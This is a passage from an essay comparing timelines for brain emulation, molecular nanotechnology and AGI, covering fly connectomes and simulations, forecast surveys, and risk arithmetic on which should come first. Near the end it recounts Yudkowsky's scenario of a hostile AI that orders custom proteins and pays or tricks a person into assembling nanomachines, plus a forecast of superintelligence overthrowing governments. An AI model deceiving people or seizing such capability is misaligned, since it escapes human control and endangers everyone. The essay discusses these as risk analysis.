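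Eth concluded that emulation was unlikely without nanoscale probes that could work in large numbers inside a living brain and measure many chemicals at once. Sandberg and Bostrom thought nanotechnology would only speed up work on emulation.

The two sides disagreed less about biology than this suggests. Sandberg and Bostrom also counted more than 200 of the rarer chemicals, and thought that modelling all their interactions was probably crucial. But copying a brain may not require measuring every synapse while the brain is alive. If experiments on many mice showed how a synapse's shape and proteins determine its behaviour, researchers could apply the rule to synapses in a preserved brain. Eth objected that brain cells can behave quite differently in a dish. That is a good reason to experiment on living animals, but the instruments need not be nanoscale.

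Eth also argued that probes would help emulation more than neuromorphic AI, because they reveal details that an emulation has to get right. The designers of a neuromorphic AI need only general principles and can fill any gaps with their own algorithms. Eth wanted emulation to have this advantage because he considered it safer.

Even if probes sped up emulation more than neuromorphic AI, emulation would not necessarily come first. Suppose that without probes neuromorphic AI would take 20 years and emulation 40, and that probes would save 5 years for neuromorphic AI and 15 for emulation. Neuromorphic AI would still arrive ten years earlier. Eth's conclusion requires that the two would arrive at about the same time without probes, which he thought reasonable because they have so much in common. But the first probes would probably record from small circuits, and a neuromorphic designer may need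 to understand only a few circuits well.

### Tracing the wires

In 2008 the slowest part of the work was following each nerve fibre from slice to slice by hand. Sandberg and Bostrom cited a rate of one to two hours per cubic micrometre. At that rate, a cubic millimetre would take at least 500,000 working years.

Neural networks now do the first round of tracing. They learn from examples that people have traced, then predict which pixels in neighbouring slices belong to the same cell. They sometimes cut one neuron in two or join two neurons together, so people check and correct the results.

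The fruit fly shows how much labour this saves. In 2024, a consortium published the wiring of an adult female's brain, which has 139,255 neurons. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a map of a male's brain and nerve cord, produced by Google, the Janelia Research Campus and other partners. *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (新智元, 2026) reports that the project took ten years, covered 166,700 neurons and needed 44 person-years of human checking, or about half an hour per neuron. A fly's nervous system occupies roughly a tenth of a cubic millimetre, so tracing it by hand at the 2008 rate would have taken some 50,000 working years or more. This comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage, because people can work much faster if they trace only the centre line of each fibre.

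Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the total inflation-adjusted cost per neuron fell from $16,500 for the first map of the worm *C. elegans*, in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Faster microscopes account for part of the fall.

In mammals, checking the AI's work has been the largest expense. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the British research charity the Wellcome Trust for mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and human checking another $7–21 billion. Newer tracing software makes at most a tenth as many errors of the most important kinds. Zanichelli and colleagues think that, for cubic-millimetre samples, this makes checking cost about as much as imaging. If the same held for a whole mouse brain, the total would be around half a billion dollars.

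The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is only a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have checked a small fraction of the neurons. In a human sample of similar size, they have fully checked 104 of about 16,000 neurons. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

### Simulated flies

In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, connected a model of the female fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked and groomed its antennae. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model has all 139,255 neurons and about fifty million synapses. It represents each neuron by a single voltage. Incoming signals raise or lower this voltage, which drifts back towards a resting value, and the neuron fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. This is level 4 on the 2008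 scale, and it leaves out the processing inside branches that Eth considered important. The synapses never change, so the simulated fly cannot learn or form a memory. The female map also lacks the nerve cord, which contains the circuits that move a fly's legs, so other software had to replace them.

The male map includes the nerve cord and its links to the brain, and amateurs began using it within days. Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, took two days to put a simulated fly into Minecraft with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined many similar demonstrations and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. One simulated fly appeared to play the music game Beat Saber, but it had been overtrained on a single song and made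 little use of what it saw.

A wiring map shows which neurons connect but not, for example, how quickly each kind responds. The most careful work estimates such missing values by training a model. In 2024, researchers at Janelia and the University of Tübingen built a network from the wiring of the fly's visual system and adjusted the unknown values until it could detect motion in videos. The activity of the simulated neurons then matched recordings from real flies, although the researchers had not trained the network on those recordings.

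The Janelia team has since extended the method to walking, according to 许悦's report from a November conference, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (2026). The team connected each of a simulated fly's 96 leg muscles to its motor neurons, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to sensory neurons. When the researchers prompted the fly to turn, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern like a live fly's. Activating those neurons while the fly was walking made it turn.

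| Model | What it reproduced | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Worm models | Some specific behaviours | Most chemical signalling |
| Eon's fly, March 2026 | Walking and grooming | Learning, memory and the nerve cord |
| Janelia's visual system, 2024 | Activity of motion-detecting neurons | The rest of the brain and the body |
| Janelia's walking fly, November 2026 | Turning, with realistic activity in some neurons | Direct measurements of many neural properties |
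| Simulations near human scale | The approximate number of neurons | A real person's wiring |

Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a much harder test. Researchers would train an insect, scan its brain, and see whether the emulation still had the trained response and could learn new ones. Eon's fly would fail the second part because its synapses are fixed. Passing the first part requires a scan that shows the strength of each synapse. Working out how a brain functions from its structure alone remains unsolved, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Training a model on a task is a partial substitute when biologists know what a circuit does, as they do for motion detection. It cannot recover a particular person's memories, because no task shared by everyone with the same kind of brain would reveal them.

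### What nanotechnology has contributed

Progress since 2008 has come almost entirely from microscopy, AI and ordinary computer chips. A single graphics processor can now run a model of an insect's nervous system. A mouse model would need one to two terabytes of memory, the capacity of four to seven top processors, and a simplified human brain model perhaps a thousand times more. Spending by AI developers has paid for much of the improvement in these chips, so AI has helped with running emulations as well as with tracing.

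Whether Eth's probes have played any part depends on how broadly "probe" is defined. To record from neurons in living animals, neuroscientists often insert a gene that makes the neurons produce a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell. The protein is a few nanometres across and works inside the brain, so it fits a broad definition of a nanoscale probe. Researchers have used such proteins to record from about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex. But the proteins come from genetic engineering, not from mechanosynthesis or nanofactories.

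Emulation lags most in recording brain activity. Calcium imaging usually takes between 1 and 30 pictures per second, too slow to catch every signal in many kinds of neuron. Chemical sensors detect only a few of the hundreds of chemicals that matter. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The closest attempts reached about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and half the nervous system in the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such recordings to remain extremely difficult in mammals because of physical limits. Probes like those Eth described would help with this problem.

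Zanichelli and colleagues propose a way around it. Researchers would study small animals thoroughly enough to learn how structure and chemistry determine activity, then apply what they learned to maps of larger brains. Expansion microscopy could provide the chemical data. In this method, a gel makes preserved tissue swell so that an ordinary light microscope can distinguish features about 20 nanometres apart, while dyes mark particular proteins. If this works, emulation will not require nanotechnology. But it is still only a plan, and no animal has yet been emulated by any method, so Eth could still be right. Progress may also be slow because fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation.

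### Learning from the brain before copying it

According to Bostrom's idea of technology coupling, work on emulation would produce neuromorphic AI first. Most regions of the cortex have a similar layered structure, so a researcher who discovered how one small piece learns might be able to build a general learning machine from many copies of it. Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned this possibility. An AI developer could build such a machine without mapping the billions of neurons that emulation would require.

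This argument conflicts somewhat with the hypothesis that nobody needs to understand a brain to copy it. If the hypothesis is true, a team could map and run a whole brain without discovering any principle that an AI developer could use. A map of the worm's wiring has been available for forty years, and its main contribution to AI has been a minor family of programs called liquid neural networks. The spillover is more likely if emulation needs a good deal of theory, for instance to work out which details a model can omit.

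AI did borrow from neuroscience earlier. Its artificial neurons are crude versions of real ones, and the first networks to recognise photographs well owed part of their design to studies of the visual cortex in cats. These were broad ideas from decades before anyone had mapped a fly's brain. Engineers first developed the design behind today's language models to translate text, and the brain has no known close equivalent of the method used to train these models. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) describes modern AI as fundamentally different from models of brains, despite the similar vocabulary.

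AI built this way has far overtaken anything based on a brain scan. In the year that it had its great successes in mathematics, the best whole-brain models could produce walking, turning and grooming. Bostrom described brain scanning helping AI, but so far AI has mostly helped brain scanning and modelling, by tracing neurons and filling in missing values. Neuromorphic AI could still be the first AGI if present methods stall, but the race Eth describes between neuromorphic AI and emulation matters less if a third kind of AI is ahead of both.

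Knowledge of the brain could still improve AI. A brain runs on about 20 watts. A ten-year-old has heard perhaps a hundred million words, whereas developers train leading language models on more than ten trillion. If neuroscientists found out how children learn so much from so few words, AI developers could use the answer long before anyone had emulated a child's brain.

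## Forecasts of which arrives first, and how earlier forecasts turned out

Many people publish estimates of when AGI will arrive, and some revise them every few months. There are almost no comparable forecasts for molecular nanotechnology or brain enhancement, and the largest recent survey to touch on brain emulation had no question about when it would arrive. Predicting which technology will come first therefore means comparing AGI estimates from thousands of people with guesses about the other two from a handful.

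### Dates for AGI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecast dates for AGI have moved earlier over the past five years in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. The markets and models now centre on the 2030s, while surveys give later dates. In 2023, thousands of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The same researchers gave 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of the gap may be the time it takes to put machines to work, but wording also matters. Sarma and colleagues note that rephrasing a question about the same event can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

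In 2023, AI researchers' median estimate was a 5% chance that AI could do their job by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. That estimate already looks badly wrong. By November 2026, METR attributed most of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic to AI, and some forecasters expected AI to replace the researchers within about a year.

A newer panel gave a later date for AGI than the 2023 survey did, even though its target was easier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel, which included AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events). Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the median date was 2050. The panel's definition of AGI required it to outperform experts in the top 10% at 90% of non-physical work, for no more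 than five times what a person costs. Lee contrasts this with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, which predicted in October that AGI would arrive in 2027 but did not define it, so nobody will be able to score the prediction fairly. But the panel answered in April and May, before most of the year's famous results in mathematics and before METR's study.

That study changed several forecasters' minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. In August, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They extended several trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI carries out, and got dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They also got a median of February 2027 from the runs of their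 older simulation in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold.

Even with its most aggressive settings, the simulation used in the last method had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Because it was so inaccurate about the present, its later forecasts may also be wrong, and Lifland and colleagues could not establish why it had failed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thought that many people were only now reacting to evidence they should have accepted months earlier.

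The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he argues that AI research suits AI even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts, and proving one conjecture after another yields few. AI companies mostly want to know whether a method works, so persistence and broad knowledge of neighbouring fields are enough for a great deal of progress. His comparison leaves out the fact that AI research needs expensive experiments and mathematics mostly does not.

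Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the next step in the argument, that AI could keep improving itself a very long way with a roughly fixed stock of computing power and data, fitting perhaps ten years of progress into six months. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that this would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, gave more than 50%. Erdil still expects full automation by about 2040, so the two disagree more about how fast the change will come than about whether it will.

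Far lower numbers come from breaking the question into steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, listed ten things that would have to happen before AI could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004.

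The first three factors are the invention of the algorithms, a way for AI to learn faster than people, and a running cost below $25 an hour. The rest cover robots, chip and power production, and the avoidance of regulation, delay, war, pandemics and depression. Most of these would delay deployment more than invention, so the estimate is a poor guide to when AGI, as defined here, will exist. But the first three factors alone have a combined probability of only 3.8%. The lowest, 16% for running cost, depends on a guess that AGI would need about as much computing as a human brain and that hardware would become at most a hundred times more cost-efficient. MacAskill and Moorhouse's later estimate that the cost of running AI of a given ability falls tenfold a year suggests that 16% is too low.

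| Forecaster | Made | What would have to happen | Date or probability | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, as Sarma and colleagues report | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 50% by 2047 | Survey |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 2023 | AI does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less | 0.4% by 2043 | Ten conditional probabilities |
| Expert panel, as Lee reports | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms top experts at 90% of non-physical work | Median 2050 | Survey |
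| Benaich, as Lee reports | October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 | Judgement |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Trends, simulation and judgement |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI equals the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Argument from mathematics |
| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Judgement |

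No one can yet say which of these methods predicts AGI best, because no AGI forecast has come true. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts about smaller steps and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen.

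Todd's finding gives some reason to move the panel's 2050 forecast earlier. It is a weaker reason to accept 2027, because forecasters who expected AGI soon have not always underestimated progress. Respondents to a survey about 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their median predictions of benchmark scores were about right, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also found, but they underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. In their November forecasts, Lifland's group and Patel both relied on METR's study, so their agreement is not two separate pieces of evidence.

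### Dates for everything else

Sandberg and Bostrom, who wrote the 2008 roadmap, put the chance of brain emulation by 2064 at roughly 50%. More recent evidence is indirect. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters about computers capable of subjective experience for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The median participant gave a 50% chance that one would exist by 2050. The median estimates for what the first would be were 50% for a machine-learning system and 15% for a brain simulation, with 20% for no digital mind ever existing.

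The 15% is the chance that the first conscious computer will be a brain simulation, not the chance that emulation will ever succeed. In their comments, some participants expected emulation only in the distant future or after AGI, though it might come first under a coordinated ban on building AGI by machine learning. Others thought AI could make emulation arrive sooner. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important, which would tend to make the forecast dates too early.

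The closest thing to an expert survey on molecular nanotechnology is a 1995 *Wired* magazine poll of five people on when someone would build a molecular assembler. Drexler predicted 2015, Hall predicted 2010, and Richard Smalley, who later became the idea's best-known critic, predicted 2000. The average was 2011. The most informed recent guess is from the computational physicist who examined Yudkowsky's scenario in 2023 and thought nanofactories would take at least sixty years at the 2023 rate of progress, if they were ever built.

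One reason for the shortage is that forecasters have little to extrapolate. AI has hundreds of benchmarks with years of scores, whereas the Ottawa company's success rates for removing and placing atoms go back only to 2025. Another is that few people would notice an accurate nanotechnology forecast. A forecasting platform could still ask useful questions about the next decade, such as when someone will first build a moving part by mechanosynthesis and detach it from the surface.

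Brain enhancement is harder to forecast because it covers different technologies, such as drugs and implants, and a date for one would not help predict a date for another. Elon Musk made one of the few predictions specific enough to check. In 2017 he told the writer Tim Urban that people without disabilities might use Neuralink's technology in about eight to ten years. The early end of that range has passed, and all the company's results in people still involve compensating for lost abilities.

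The earliest date for genetic enhancement follows from biology rather than from a survey. Repeated embryo selection would take at least about thirty-one years to produce adult researchers, so a laboratory that began in 2027 would have its first around 2058. Every median date for AGI in the table is earlier.

| Technology | Forecaster | What would have to happen | Date or probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
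| Emulation | Sandberg and Bostrom | A working whole brain emulation | About 50% by 2064 | Technical trends and judgement |
| Emulation | Caviola and Saad's participants, 2025 | A brain simulation is the first conscious computer | 15% | Survey |
| Nanotechnology | Five researchers in *Wired*, 1995 | An assembler | Average 2011 | Survey |
| Nanotechnology | Computational physicist, 2023 | A nanofactory | 2083 or later, if ever | Judgement, at the pace of 2023 |
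| Enhancement | Musk, 2017 | An implant that people without disabilities can use | About 2025–2027 | Judgement |
| Enhancement | None, only an earliest date | Adults from repeated embryo selection | Not before about 2058 | Time to grow up |

### Forecasts of harm

Nanotechnology and AI have appeared side by side in at least one survey, though it concerned deaths and not dates. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants at an Oxford conference in July 2008 how likely various disasters were before 2100. These are some of the median answers:

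| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| The worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| The worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Participants considered nanotechnology weapons more likely than AI to kill a million people, but equally likely to kill everyone. They thought that if AI did kill a million people, there was a roughly even chance that it would kill everyone. Anyone who gave nanotechnology weapons a 25% chance of killing a million people by 2100 must have thought such weapons at least 25% likely to exist by then. For superintelligent AI, the same reasoning gives a minimum of only 10%. These are lower limits, so they don't show that participants expected nanotechnology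 first.

Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey informal and left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. More importantly here, if a superintelligence designed nanotechnology weapons that killed a million people, a participant could have counted the deaths under nanotechnology weapons, superintelligence or both. The survey therefore can't show whether participants saw the two dangers as separate.

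Recent surveys of harm mostly leave out nanotechnology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. These figures don't show that people have become more worried since 2008, because 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million. Some individuals have made much more extreme forecasts. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

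### What separate forecasts cannot show

Separate forecasts for AGI and nanotechnology give almost no information about how one affects the other, because the same two probabilities are consistent with very different relationships. Suppose one survey puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at 60% and another puts the chance of nanotechnology by then at 30%. If the two are independent, the chance of nanotechnology without AGI is 0.30 × 0.40, or 12%. If nanotechnology can come only from AGI, the chance is zero. If AGI would prevent nanotechnology, it is 30%.

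Separate forecasts for each technology are also not enough to calculate the probability that one arrives before the other, because that depends on whether their dates are linked. Suppose the median date is 2040 for AGI and 2050 for nanotechnology, each with a standard deviation of 15 years. If the two dates are independent, AGI comes first with a probability of about 68%. If nanotechnology always follows ten years after AGI, because AGI invents it, AGI is certain to come first, even though each date is as uncertain as before.

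Measuring synergy would require asking the same forecaster at least two questions: how likely is a nanofactory by 2060 if AGI arrives by 2035, and how likely is it if AGI has not arrived by 2060? A large difference would show that the forecaster links the two technologies, but not why, since they could share a cause. Asking how likely a nanofactory is by 2060 if governments successfully ban AGI from 2027 and nothing else changes would come closer to measuring cause. Swapping the two technologies in these questions would test the link in the other direction, and similar questions could cover brain enhancement.

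No published survey appears to have asked any of these questions. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions about AGI for a different reason: a government can do little with a probability unless it knows which policies would change it.

The closest existing examples concern other technologies. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of cheap, capable robots by 2043 at 60%, assuming that AI had the right algorithms, learned fast and ran cheaply, and they expected AGI to speed up robotics. They also wrote that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster, and that their estimate without that assumption was substantially lower. They gave no figure for the lower estimate, but the method would work equally well for nanofactories. Caviola and Saad show that surveys can ask such questions too. They told participants to assume that the first digital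 mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040, then asked how quickly the population of digital minds would grow.

A rough conditional forecast is possible by combining the computational physicist's guess with the speed-ups from the models of research. Take sixty years of work from 2023, done at the ordinary pace until AGI arrives and at a faster pace afterwards:

| AGI arrives | Nanofactory if AGI speeds the work up 2.5 times | Nanofactory if AGI speeds it up 10 times |
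|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2051 | 2035 |
| 2040 | 2057 | 2044 |
| 2050 | 2063 | 2053 |
| Not before the nanofactory | 2083 | 2083 |

The dates are probably too early, since sixty years was the physicist's minimum, though they ignore any help from AI before AGI. The differences between the rows are more useful. For every year that AGI comes sooner, the nanofactory comes about seven months sooner with the smaller speed-up and nearly eleven months sooner with the larger one. Someone who moved their AGI forecast from 2040 to 2030 after reading METR's study should therefore have made their nanotechnology forecast six to nine years earlier, but hardly anyone keeps one.

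### How the older forecasts turned out

Several people mentioned earlier made forecasts that are now old enough to compare with what happened. Neither AGI nor a nanofactory exists yet, so most judgments of the forecasts' accuracy are provisional.

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open, and plausible |
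| Drexler | 1995 | An assembler in 2015 | Wrong |
| Bostrom | 1998 | A case for superintelligence by 2033 | Open, and plausible |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Full molecular nanotechnology around 2025, strong AI around 2029 | First wrong, second open |
| Aaronson | 2008 | Human-level AI after many more centuries or millennia | Probably wrong |
| Hall | 2009 | Real AI around 2019, nanotechnology around 2029 | First too early, second open and unlikely |
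| Kurzweil | 2024 | Human-level AI by 2029, brains linked to computers by nanobots in the 2030s | Open |

Vinge's dates have held up best so far. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, recalls that in 1993 Vinge predicted superintelligence between 2005 and 2030. The range is wide, but 2030 was then 37 years away, and many forecasters now expect superintelligence around that time. Vinge was less accurate about the order of his four routes. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building pure AI, but AI is now far ahead.

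Bostrom based his date on computer hardware. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* he estimated that matching the brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and that computers would pass the upper figure between 2015 and 2024 if they kept improving at the same rate. AI did begin to advance rapidly in those years. But he expected the software to come largely from neuroscience, and today's leading systems owe little to recent brain research. In a postscript ten years later, he explained that he had set out only the case for superintelligence arriving before 2033, and that he would give it less than a 50% chance.

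Kurzweil is the only person in the table who gave dates for both nanotechnology and AI and put nanotechnology first. His dates were only four years apart, so a modest delay to nanotechnology was enough to reverse the order. His date for AI has held up well. He kept 2029 in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), when most AI researchers still expected a much later date. He moved the nanobots that would connect brains to computers into the 2030s, and nothing built in a laboratory so far suggests they will be ready by then.

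Hall predicted that AI would arrive first and nanotechnology about a decade later. The order looks right, since AI now solves famous problems in mathematics, while mechanosynthesis has so far produced a pattern of 18 atoms. But his date for AI was too early, and his date for nanotechnology had already slipped. In the 1995 *Wired* survey he expected an assembler in 2010, and in a 2009 post he expected one in about 2029. Kurzweil's date for AI, by contrast, stayed the same over the nineteen years between his two books.

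Drexler's forecast of 2015 is off by more than a decade. His 1986 expectation that AI and molecular engineering would develop side by side has not come true so far either, but AI's results with proteins give some support to his more recent view that AI would enable molecular design.

In a 2008 blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that after reading Kurzweil's book he doubted a singularity would come before 2045 "or even 2300", mainly because human-level AI depended on easier questions that nobody could yet answer. He compared it to the hardest problems in mathematics, where even the best mathematicians can't judge how far they are from a solution. He also warned that exponential trends run into obstacles, and said he knew from his own work on AI how much was left to do.

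Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was treating ignorance as knowledge. If nobody knows how to build AI, he argued, nobody knows that it is far away either, and flight and atomic energy had still seemed fifty years away when they were five. Yudkowsky had the better argument, because Aaronson's comparison with mathematics supports a wide range of dates, including early ones, and gives no reason to settle on centuries. Aaronson did allow for surprises, and his doubts about nanobots and uploading remain reasonable. In 2022 he took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI, which suggests he no longer thought the problem could wait for centuries.

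Another commenter, Michael Vassar, argued that nanotechnology was more predictable than AI. He said AI might need unknown discoveries, whereas nanotechnology was the culmination of precision machining and had become a series of engineering challenges. AI then advanced quickly once companies spent heavily on a method that few people understood, while nanotechnology received very little money. Knowing the technical route is little help in predicting when a technology will arrive if its funding can't be predicted.

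These scores are weak evidence about whom to believe now. Nearly all of them depend on the rapid rise of AI since about 2012, so the seven rows aren't independent tests. If AI had stalled in 2020, Vinge, Bostrom and Kurzweil would look worse and Aaronson would look better. The table also favors people who are still remembered. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and optimism about AI would have looked foolish in a table of forecasts from the 1960s.

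Even fewer forecasts covered the order of arrival. Only Kurzweil and Hall gave separate dates for AI and nanotechnology, and they disagreed about which would come first, so one of them was almost certain to look right whatever happened. Neither published a probability, so readers cannot tell whether Hall was nearly sure that AI would come first or thought it only slightly more likely than not.

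## Arguments over which technology should come first

In a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, Bostrom argued that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology, because a superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology but not vice versa. His main worry about nanotechnology was that people would use it in war or terrorism. Humanity might avoid that danger altogether if superintelligence came first and went well, but would have to survive both technologies if nanotechnology came first. Bostrom expected someone to build superintelligence sooner or later, so he thought the safest course was to build it "with great care, as soon as possible".

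### One gamble or two

Suppose, purely for illustration, that superintelligence has a 20% chance of destroying humanity when it arrives, and nanotechnology a 10% chance. If superintelligence comes first, and a good one removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, the total is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28,

or 28%. On these numbers Bostrom's order is clearly better. But putting nanotechnology first might also give researchers more time to learn how to make superintelligence safe. If they used that time to halve the AI risk, the total would be

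0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19,

or 19%, which is slightly better than 20%.

The two orders are equally dangerous if the extra time reduces the AI risk to about 11%. If nanotechnology is the more dangerous of the two, no amount of preparation can justify putting it first, because nanotechnology alone would be riskier than going straight to superintelligence. Estimates of the AI risk vary enough to affect which order is safer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites one survey in which experts gave human-level AI an average 18% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, and another in which the median expert gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance. Someone who accepts the 5% and keeps the 10% for nanotechnology should want AI first, however useful the extra time would be.

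Other assumptions change the totals too:

| Assumption | Superintelligence first | Nanotechnology first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither technology changes the other's risk | 28% | 28% |
| A good superintelligence removes the nanotechnology risk | 20% | 28% |
| It does, and extra time halves the AI risk | 20% | 19% |
| It does, but nanotechnology raises the AI risk to 30% | 20% | 37% |
| Superintelligence raises the nanotechnology risk to 15% | 32% | 28% |

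The order matters only if at least one technology changes the danger from the other. Bostrom explained in 2002 how superintelligence might reduce the danger from nanotechnology. By speeding up all work in the field, it would shorten the period in which dangerous self-copying machines existed but defences against them did not. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, replied that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders.

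Nielsen goes further in *ASI existential risk*, arguing that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is its power, which would make other dangerous technologies easier to create whether or not the machine escaped human control. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could bring nanotechnology sooner and put it in more hands, which could raise the nanotechnology risk to 15%. Bostrom's argument works best if a single well-intentioned superintelligence is powerful enough to restrain everyone else, which is far from certain when several rival companies are building leading AI systems.

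A hostile superintelligence might also use nanotechnology. In "Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined how this could happen within about a week. An AI designs proteins and emails the DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes them to order. It then pays someone to mix the vials, or tricks them into it. The proteins form a crude machine that takes instructions, perhaps as sound from a loudspeaker, and builds better machines.

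Yudkowsky presented this as something he had merely thought of, and a week looks very short for the laboratory work that seems necessary to get from designed proteins to a nanofactory. But if anything like it is possible, part of the danger from nanotechnology is already included in the 20% for superintelligence, and preventing people from developing nanotechnology would not remove that part.

The case for rushing to build AI was strongest when nanotechnology seemed close. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, a satirical forum post, quotes Yudkowsky in 1999 giving humanity at most a 30% chance of survival. He expected a nanotechnological war before 2015 and thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to become superhuman, so he wanted to build one faster and was not "picky" about what kind. The war did not happen, so rushing would have meant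 accepting the real danger of a hastily built superintelligence to avoid a threat that was not imminent.

The post also takes the reasoning to an absurd conclusion. A one-in-10⁴⁰ chance of saving 10⁵² future lives would be worth a trillion lives, so at $3,000 a life, funders should offer $3 quadrillion for it. Bostrom's argument does not depend on such tiny probabilities, but it does require a fairly good idea of which danger is larger and which is nearer.

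### The danger of waiting

The example treats the nanotechnology risk as a one-time 10% risk, but it might last for as long as nations had nanoweapons and no superintelligence to restrain them. Suppose the risk is 1% a year. Over ten years this comes to 9.6%, close to the figure in the example. But if researchers need twenty years to halve the AI risk, the nanotechnology risk grows to 18% and the total to about 26%. Developing nanotechnology first is then riskier than developing superintelligence first, even though the extra time reduced the AI risk as its supporters hoped.

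*State vs. step risk*, an entry in an online reference work on effective altruism, calls a danger of this kind a state risk, and credits the distinction between state and step risks to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk grows with the time people spend in a situation. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from a change, such as switching on the first superintelligence. Waiting does not increase a step risk, and may reduce it if people prepare.

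Whether to delay superintelligence therefore depends on how quickly delay reduces the risk from AI and how quickly other existential risks accumulate. Suppose the world without superintelligence has a 0.1% annual risk of some other existential catastrophe, and building it now would carry a 20% risk. A year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the AI risk by more than 0.08 percentage points (0.1% of the 80% chance that the AI would have gone well). If the annual risk from everything else is 1%, the delay has to lower the AI risk by more than 0.8 percentage points.

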